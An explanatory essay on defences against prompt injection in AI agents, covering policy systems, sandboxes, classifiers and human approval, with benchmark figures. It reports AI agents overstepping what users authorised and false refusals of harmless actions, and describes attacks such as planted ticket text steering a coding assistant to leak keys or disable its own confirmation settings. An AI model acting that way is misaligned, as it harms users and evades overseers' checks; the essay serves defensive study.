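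On three of AgentDojo's environments, ROPE let through 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks, and two earlier defences offered a similar balance of security and usefulness. ROPE also depends on the model that sets the rules. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than the agents it protected. When Gemini 3 Flash set the rules instead, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose to 5.8%. Preventing Gemini from loosening the default rules cut the rate to zero, but the agent then completed fewer than one task in five.

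| Design and benchmark | Model | Tasks completed: undefended, defended | Successful attacks: undefended, defended | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5%, 30.0% | 30.7%, 0% | Wen and colleagues |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84%, 50% | 152 attacks, none | Costa and colleagues |
| AgentSys, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5%, 64.4% | 30.7%, 0.8% | Wen and colleagues |
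| CaMeL, AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7%, 0% | 49.6%, 0% | Ma and colleagues |
| ROPE, AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7%, 36.7% | 49.6%, 0.3% | Ma and colleagues |

The table is not a fair ranking of the designs, because the FIDES, AgentSys and ROPE results come from each design's own developers, while both sets of CaMeL results come from developers of competing designs.

### The Rule of Two

A company can apply the same idea more crudely without building an interpreter or labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three abilities an agent can have: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Meta advises giving an agent at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

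The software company's coding assistant has all three. It reads customers' tickets, it can open the file with the access key, and it can contact any website. The company could run the assistant on tickets in an environment that contains no keys. It could instead stop the assistant from communicating externally or making changes while it reads tickets, or let it read only text written by staff. Any of these would prevent the theft of the key, but each takes away something the programmers may want.

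An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injection from the web is still in its context window, so by the rule's logic the agent should also lose its ability to make changes.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply when first designing an agent, but it treats the whole session the same way. CaMeL tracks each value separately, so it can let an assistant read a hostile email and then write to a trusted colleague. Under the Rule of Two, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and the user's inbox can write only to trusted recipients or with a person's approval. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some useful agents badly, such as those that run in the background, and warns that it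 does not cover less serious harm such as false statements in an agent's answer.

### False content in a permitted step

An agent with a fixed plan can still pass on false information. If a ticket names the wrong file as the cause of a failed login, the assistant can follow its plan exactly and give the programmer a false diagnosis. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email contains an instruction for the reading model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would still send that summary to the right person.

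Most of the attacks that got past ROPE were of this kind. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 that succeeded in their standard tests. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user, which required no tool call. In another 21, it put harmful content into a step that ROPE correctly permitted. For example, a user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the article contained an instruction to send her a link. ROPE let the agent send the link because the user had chosen Alice as the recipient and ROPE does not restrict the wording of a message.

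A policy could also require every message to contain only trusted content. The agent then could not complete its task, which was to send a summary of an outside article.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests make the agent's important decision depend on an outside document. One AgentDyn task asks the agent to pay an electricity bill by following the instructions in the bill. The account number appears nowhere else, so ROPE blocked the payment even when there was no attack. In tests without attacks, 215 of 411 tasks failed, and ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of these. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. Like the agent that cannot tell whether a department head really approved a refund, ROPE needs another source to check against, such as a record of earlier payments to the electricity company.

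Programming is difficult for a different reason. A programmer looking for a bug does not know at the start which files will matter, and an agent may find halfway through that a package is missing. Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents must therefore be able to revise their plans and policies. AgentDojo rarely tests this ability, since by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require it. That probably helps explain why CaMeL completed 30% of AgentDojo's tasks but none of AgentDyn's with the same model.

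If the plan can change, untrusted text can influence it again. Xiang and colleagues propose that a model should judge each change from a short, structured description, without access to the raw text that prompted it. They accept that this will not settle every case. If a troubleshooting page recommends a malicious package that looks relevant, installing it may seem to be exactly what the user wanted, so a person or a company rule may have to decide whether to allow it.

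### The labour of writing policies

Every design that uses fixed rules needs someone to decide what the rules are. For CaMeL, someone must decide which recipients are trusted and who may read which data, then keep those decisions up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still has not fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, users will constantly be asked for approval and may start agreeing to everything.

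Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the descriptions of all the tools and draft a table of sensitive values with a default rule for each, then reviewed the table themselves. They need to do this only once for each set of tools, but any tool or value missing from the table has no protection. The company would have to update its table whenever it connected a new MCP server. AgentSys needs no table because models decide which tools can change something and which calls to approve, so its protection depends on those models being right.

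The third-party skill remains a problem no matter who writes the policies. FIDES and ROPE both assume that the agent's tools and their descriptions are trustworthy and that attacks can come only from the data the tools return. If the company installs a malicious skill and treats its instructions as part of the agent's configuration, those instructions can shape the plan from the start.

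## Rules and limited permissions for each action

A malicious skill or a persuasive ticket may still lead the coding assistant to choose a harmful step. The assistant has to request a tool call to carry out that step, and the company can put a program between the assistant and its tools to decide whether the call may run. Security engineers call this action authorisation. The program only compares the requested call with the calls the company permits, so it does not have to recognise the injection.

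### From a proposed call to a decision

A tool call has a fixed structure. It names a tool and gives a value for each argument, such as the recipient and text of an email. A simple rule can check these values, but it could not reliably check the paragraphs of a support ticket.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls an agent's tool calls with rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. When the agent requests a call, Progent checks the forbidding rules for that tool first and refuses the call if one matches. Otherwise, it runs the call only if an allowing rule matches, so the policy works as an allowlist and blocks any tool it doesn't mention.

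By default, a refused call returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. A rule can also stop the agent or leave the decision to the user.

Developers can build Progent into the agent's own program, where it can check every tool. Users who cannot change that program can run Progent as a separate proxy, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent.

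### A policy for the coding assistant

Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to fix the login fault described in ticket 4127. A short policy for this task might look like this:

```
refuse every call unless a rule below allows it

forbid  read_file     if path is /project/config/keys
allow   read_ticket   if ticket is 4127
allow   read_file     if path is inside /project
allow   edit_file     if path is inside /project/src or /project/tests
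allow   run_tests     if fewer than 20 runs so far
allow   reply_ticket  if ticket is 4127
                      and text is at most 1,000 characters
                      and no reply sent so far
ask     install_package
```

If the ticket contains an instruction to open the key file, the first rule stops the call however the customer worded it. The assistant cannot send anything to an outside web address either, because no rule allows web requests. It has no tool for deleting files, though it could empty one by editing it.

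The reply to the customer is a permitted call that could do harm. The attacker wrote ticket 4127 and will see the reply, so they could plant an instruction to include a passage of the company's private source code in it. The call would meet all three conditions. The caps limit the loss to 1,000 characters, but they don't check whether the text explains the fault or contains stolen code.

The program must keep a count to cap the number of runs or replies. The conditions in Progent's published rule language refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule can limit the size of one payment but not the total of ten payments.

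Policy languages differ in how much they can express. Progent's rules use JSON Schema, a standard way to describe permitted data, partly because language models write it well. CaMeL's policies are short programs, which can make more complicated checks. Cedar is a language for access rules in ordinary software, and Xiang and colleagues give an example Cedar rule that lets one named user view one named document. They note that richer languages make policies harder to enforce.

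### Limited credentials

A policy can contain mistakes, so the company should also limit what the assistant's accounts can do. If the assistant uses the programmer's account, the ticket system will let it do anything the programmer can do there. A separate account can have far fewer permissions. It also lets security staff see in the logs which actions the assistant took and disable its access without locking out the programmer.

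Many tasks need only read access. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks through unread emails for urgent ones. It needs to list and read messages, but not to delete or answer them. A read-only credential would prevent it from doing either, even if an injection took control of it. It could still leak what it read through another tool.

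Services often do not offer permissions narrow enough for a single task. OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to an account with another service, might let an agent make transfers in general when the user only wants it to send $100 to Bob. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues criticise this in *PAuth* and propose a system in which a request authorises only the specific operations it implies. With an ordinary OAuth permission, the company's own policy has to check the recipient and amount.

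Tokens that expire after minutes or hours do not stop an injection that acts while the token is valid. The company can reduce this risk by having the harness hold the token and attach it to permitted requests. The assistant can then use the ticket system without the token in its context window, where an injection could make the assistant leak it.

### Sandboxes for files and processes

The policy for ticket 4127 lets the assistant run tests, and a test is a program. The rule that protects the key file applies only to the read_file tool, so a test could still open the file. A sandbox restricts the test and every program it starts. If the company runs tests in an environment that contains the source code but no keys, a test that looks for the key file will not find it.

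A sandbox can also stop programs from changing files elsewhere on the machine or shutting down other programs. It does not protect the files the assistant is supposed to edit, so the company needs to back them up.

The agent's own settings need protection too, because an agent that can change them may be able to switch off its safeguards. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Planted text led the agent to change a settings file so that commands no longer needed the user's confirmation, and the agent then ran the attacker's command.

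Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which enforces its rules in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so Argus can check what a test does after it starts. The agent may read and change files in its working folder. Argus pauses riskier operations until it has authorised them. These include sending data over the network, changing files elsewhere and deleting files that existed before the session. If Argus refuses an operation, it ends only the program that tried it, and the agent can continue with its task. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session.

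Kernel-level checks are poorly suited to some other actions. Argus authorises a network connection by its destination, so it can permit a connection to the company's email service without checking who will receive the message. A rule on the email tool can check the recipient, but it cannot control what a test program does. An agent that both sends email and runs programs needs checks in the kernel and on the email tool.

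### Making a policy for each task

Writing a policy by hand for every ticket would take too long, while one policy broad enough for every ticket would let many attacks through. Progent, PlanGuard and Argus all use a language model to derive narrower permissions from the user's request.

PlanGuard (Gong and Deng, 2026) gives a separate planning model only the user's request and the list of tools. The planner produces a reference set of the calls it expects. If the agent requests a call that exactly matches one in the set, PlanGuard runs it. If the tool does not appear in the set, PlanGuard refuses the call. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless, as when the planner wrote "last_week" and the agent wrote "lastweek".

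Like CaMeL's planning model, the planner never receives outside text. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can therefore predict a payment but cannot determine the correct amount or recipient.

In Progent, the policy can change as the agent gathers information. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read messages, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes a third policy that allows posts only to that account.

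A deterministic check then decides which changes need approval. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old policy P did not. Formally, this means A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once. If the solver finds a call that P′ allows and P does not, the change needs approval. In the example, the added tools need approval, but the limit on Slack posts does not. If a planted instruction causes the model to add a tool for sending email, the solver will detect the addition.

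Argus uses a model to list the files and internet hosts named in the request, along with what the user wants done to each. A program discards any item that does not appear word for word in the request. It also discards permission to change or delete a file unless the model can point to the user's words asking for it. If a user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but needs further authorisation to delete it. Companies can add to the list places that many tasks need, such as a package index. If these permissions do not cover an operation, Argus can ask another model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the task requires it.

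### Results and costs

The developers of each system tested it on a different benchmark, so their attack success rates do not rank the systems.

| | Progent | PlanGuard | Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it checks | Tool calls | Tool calls | Operations in the Linux kernel |
| Source of the policy | Model-written rules, updated during the task, plus optional fixed rules | Expected calls from an isolated planner | Resources named in the request, plus company settings |
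| Test | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | ORBIT, four models |
| Attack success without and with the defence | 39.9%, 1.0% | 72.8%, 0% | GPT-5.1: 97.3%, 38.9%; Claude Opus 4.7: 8.1%, 0% |
| False refusals | No separate figure | 1.49% | 0% to 27.9%, depending on the model |
| Overhead | No running-time figure | Extra model calls, not measured | 21 milliseconds to start; delay per operation not measured |

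Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test that automatically approved every expansion of the policy. It therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote the policies and does not measure the protection gained by refusing expansions. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that only made the agent recommend a different hotel, because Progent does not try to prevent these.

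On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped them all, but the people who wrote the rules could use their knowledge of which tools to trust.

Progent performed less well in outside tests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each injection over six rounds, telling it only how often earlier versions had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 7.7% of attacks got past Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points.

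The loss was much larger on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans. In *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), Progent reduced task completion from 53.3% to 6.7% with GPT-4o and from 51.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentDyn tasks offer an average of 33 tools and take about seven steps, roughly twice as many steps as AgentDojo tasks. With so many tools, Progent often set the wrong permissions, and over a long task the errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. Li and colleagues cite the Progent paper under an older title, so they may have tested an earlier version.

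Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on an agent told to obey any command in a tool's output, which made it unusually vulnerable. But InjecAgent's attacks were easier to block because most call a tool that the user's task does not need, so PlanGuard could refuse them without checking the call's arguments. The exact-match check alone stopped every attack, but it also refused 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the second model reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker who knew the design would struggle to get past it, but they did not test this.

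Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus more realistically. Their benchmark, ORBIT, has an agent run real commands on a Linux machine in 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. They judged success from evidence such as a file the attack had created, and ignored Argus's own alerts.

Argus still let many attacks through. The attack success rate fell from 55.9% to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 56.8% to 36.9% with GLM-5.2. The published improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly too large, because the rate with Argus includes 15 failed attempts to disable Argus, while the rate without Argus excludes them. Excluding them from both rates gives a fall from 97.3% to 44.1%. However, 14 of the 49 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.1 with Argus were in the user's own request, which Argus is designed to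 trust.

False refusals rarely kept the agent from finishing its tasks, because it usually had another way to finish after Argus ended one program. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alert in 27.9% of harmless scenarios, but the agent completed 97.6% of its tasks, compared with 98.4% without Argus. With GPT-5.1, CaMeL let through 45.2% of the same attacks and completed only 77.0% of tasks, although this comparison comes from Argus's developers.

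### Judging an action without knowing the reason

The same action can be right or wrong depending on why the agent chose it, but a rule checks only the action. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that permits a payment only if the user named the recipient. Like ROPE, it blocks a legitimate payment when the account details appear only in the bill. It can also permit a harmful one. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, an attacker who controls that page can raise the price, and the rule will still allow the payment because the user named Joe. A spending cap would limit the loss, but an inflated price below the cap would still be paid.

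Argus had the same difficulty with operations that are common in ordinary work. With Argus, at least 93% of attacks that tried to run the attacker's commands failed on every model. But when the injection was in a local file, a web page or search results, only 20% to 47% of attacks failed on the three models other than Claude Opus 4.7. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks read files, search and make web requests, as legitimate tasks do.

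The problem gets worse when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups by how much the request specifies. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" gives the agent everything it needs, while with a request to do everything on an online to-do list, even the choice of action depends on outside text. Without a defence, 87.5% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in the most open tasks, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% in the other two groups. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% in every group, partly because its policies for open tasks often allowed only reading. An agent with such a policy cannot complete a to-do list that requires it to change something.

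When a call's arguments differ from the plan, PlanGuard's second model reads the agent's own explanation for the call. But the agent wrote that explanation after reading the outside text, so an injection that changed the call may also have supplied a convincing reason for it. Argus withholds the agent's conversation from its judging model because an agent often repeats injected claims. The judging model sees the user's request, the operation and the programs that led to it. This makes the model harder to manipulate, but it leaves out legitimate reasons the agent found while working.

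### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

A policy that checks each call separately can permit every step of a theft. The policy for ticket 4127 lets the assistant edit a test, run it and reply to the customer. The only call it forbids is reading the access key with read_file. Without a sandbox, the edited test could read the key and print it, and the assistant could then include it in its reply.

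To handle such sequences, Argus marks any program that opens a file on a list of sensitive files. The mark spreads to any file the program writes and any program it starts. If the agent reads a password with one command, packs it into an archive with a second and uploads the archive with a third, the third program carries the mark. A marked program can send data without approval only to destinations that come from the user's request. The judging model must approve connections to any other destination, even one the company normally permits.

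The mark also spreads to the agent, because the agent reads the output of its commands, and remains for the rest of the session. After one legitimate use of a password, routine downloads may need approval from the judging model, which takes time and can wrongly block them. The method also covers only files listed as sensitive, so reading customer records in an unlisted folder leaves no mark.

Some harmful sequences of actions involve no secret. An agent could make ten payments that are each below the per-payment limit, and only a cap on the total would stop it. It could also write false information into a file the user asked it to edit, which Kashyap and colleagues say Argus cannot guarantee to prevent.

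### When a model writes the policy

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone. Having a model update them creates another risk, because the model may need to read text from an attacker. Progent first has the model judge whether the latest tool call could justify an update, without showing it the result. The model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it answers yes. At that point, an instruction planted in the result could lead the model to add the attacker's tool to the policy.

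Xiang and colleagues object that Progent gives the updating model unrestricted outside text, which exposes that model to attack. Their criticism seems to describe a version without the solver. With the solver, a deceived model cannot add a permission unnoticed, but someone still has to refuse it. Shi and colleagues tested injections aimed at the updating model while approving every change automatically, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. The solver blocked nothing in that test, so the result depended on the model resisting the injections.

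The solver also compares only how much two policies allow. Suppose the current policy permits Slack messages to anyone, and a planted message falsely identifies the attacker's account as the user's. The model may then propose allowing messages only to the attacker. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change without asking. The attacker gains no new permission, because the old policy already allowed messages to that account. However, the agent can no longer message the correct recipient. The first policy therefore has to be narrow enough, but a model may write it too broadly if the request is vague.

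A company can limit the harm from such mistakes by writing a few permanent rules itself. Progent applies these before the model's rules, and the model cannot permit anything they forbid. The software company could permanently forbid payments above a fixed amount and access to the key file, then let a model decide which source files each ticket requires. Argus instead limits each approval from its judging model to a single operation, so one wrong answer does not become a permanent rule in the kernel.

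## Approval by a person or a second model

The policy for ticket 4127 leaves one decision to the programmer. If the coding assistant tries to install a package, the program pauses and asks for approval. The programmer may know something that no rule covers, such as that the project already has a package for the job. A person can therefore settle some cases that neither a fixed rule nor a better-trained model can.

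Approval by a person works only if the request describes the action accurately and the person reads it. People stop reading when there are too many requests, so the agent can't ask about every action.

### What an approval prompt has to show

An agent that has followed a planted instruction may also describe its next action misleadingly. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that code outside the agent's control should write the description from the tool call, and that the system should then run exactly that call. They compare this to European payment rules, which tie a payer's approval to one amount and one payee, so that changing either cancels the approval. In four of the eight agent frameworks they could check, the action could still change after someone had approved it.

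Kodathala and colleagues also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the descriptions of its tool calls and 98% when code generated the descriptions from the calls. They refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the test can't show how much better descriptions would help a person.

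An accurate approval prompt can still be hard to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

The harm may also depend on earlier steps that the approval prompt leaves out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the approver no reason to refuse.

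They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
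| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. The best prompt took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one, which would add up over a day of programming. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which also gave them good reason to be suspicious.

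*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts could also show whether an action can be undone. Users could then read most carefully when a mistake would be permanent.

### How carefully people read

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands that users should approve, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a safe plan because it is a poor solution.

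Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that ran without a prompt because the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

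Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them, and they knew the experiment only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

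The experiment probably understates how well people would do at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in the study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company also benefits from the result, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

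Independent research has found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group, who answered prompts only for actions that a model referred to them, blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They set most of their rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval.

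Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The prompts were also in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of routine ones, which is closer to a programmer's usual work.

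People are even less likely to notice a problem when they are not prompted for a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. The warnings that worked best interrupted the task and took little effort to check.

### How Claude Code's automatic check works

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, covers later changes. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

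1. The program applies any fixed permission rules, which can refuse the action, let it run or require a person's approval. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program.
2. Actions that only read data, and edits to files in the working folder, normally run without further checks. Sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, a separate language model. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
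4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions never reach this slower stage, which keeps the cost down.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

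An automated run may have no user to ask for approval. In that case, the March version of the program ended the run, but the current version blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The program removes tool results and, as Argus does, the agent's explanations. If a ticket led the coding assistant to try to send the access key to a stranger, the classifier would receive the request to fix a login fault and the attempt to send a key to an outside address, but not the ticket's text.

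This also removes information that the classifier could use. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from the list or the agent made it up. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages in addition to these made it block things that users had plainly requested.

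The classifier also has to decide what the user has agreed to. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting its history, but a direct request to overwrite it can. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish its changes yet. The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the program compresses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs a guarantee that a limit will hold.

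### How often the check is wrong

The March article gives error rates for three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions came from real sessions in which Claude tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised.

| Error | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action in staff's ordinary work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an overeager action | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
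| Missed an attempted data leak written for the test | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic describes the check as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all approval prompts, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

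Later results are better, although they come from different tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not have access to part of the test set, so the improvement does not come only from fixing known cases.

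Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what work they were doing.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode and its other safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or less than one attack in 720. The models themselves stopped nearly every attack, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older model, Opus 4.7, and not to auto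 mode.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve an action every few steps. He notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions include running a second malicious package. Following setup instructions is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the classifier would be unlikely to block it.

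Less than a month later, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had got past auto mode and made Claude Code run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. A score of zero against one set of attacks did not carry over to a new one.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar check, Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 720 went to the reviewer, all of which the user would have had to review under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

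In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected actions that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the second figure to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional misses were not serious. They do not expect this kind of check ever to give firm guarantees, and their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

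In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google uses a second model to check the agent in its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that one Gemini model reads web pages and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page content. If the critic vetoes the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

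An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't reach the Critic directly. If a page about kettles leads the agent to open the user's bank account, the Critic can identify that action as unrelated to kettles, however persuasive the page was.

An attack is harder for the Critic to catch when it fits the user's task. Suppose a user asks for the best-reviewed kettle under $50, and a planted review steers the agent to a bad one at $45. Buying that kettle matches the request, and the Critic can't see the reviews that would show the agent chose badly. Some of the attacker's wording might also reach the Critic if the metadata includes text that the agent wrote after reading the page.

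It is unclear how much these limits matter in practice. Berschadski writes in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) that the Critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but neither he nor Parker gives error rates.

A checker can get some of the missing context from a trusted program instead of from a stranger's text. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. It also checks and reports whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

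Chrome's agent must also ask the user before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before signing in with a stored password, which the model never sees. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, because the browser first has to recognise these steps. The agent may then ask for permission or leave the final click to the user. Berschadski adds contracts and mass emails to the steps that need a person's approval.

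### Dividing the decisions

Asking a person to approve every consequential step makes sense when there are few such steps. Someone whose agent is buying a kettle can check the price and the seller before paying, but a programmer who gets dozens or hundreds of prompts a day can't check each one as carefully. The user can instead approve a whole plan at once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as an existing feature of the coding agent Devin. But this approval covers only the steps in the plan, and a coding agent often has to depart from the plan.

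If a model approves routine actions and refers the rest to a person, the person has fewer prompts to read but never sees the actions that the model wrongly approves. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%, and would have brought back all the prompts.

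Even when a model refers the right actions to a person, that person may make the wrong decision. The model in Yan's study referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Those few approval prompts therefore need the most care, and they need to state plainly the consequences of the action and what the user originally asked for.

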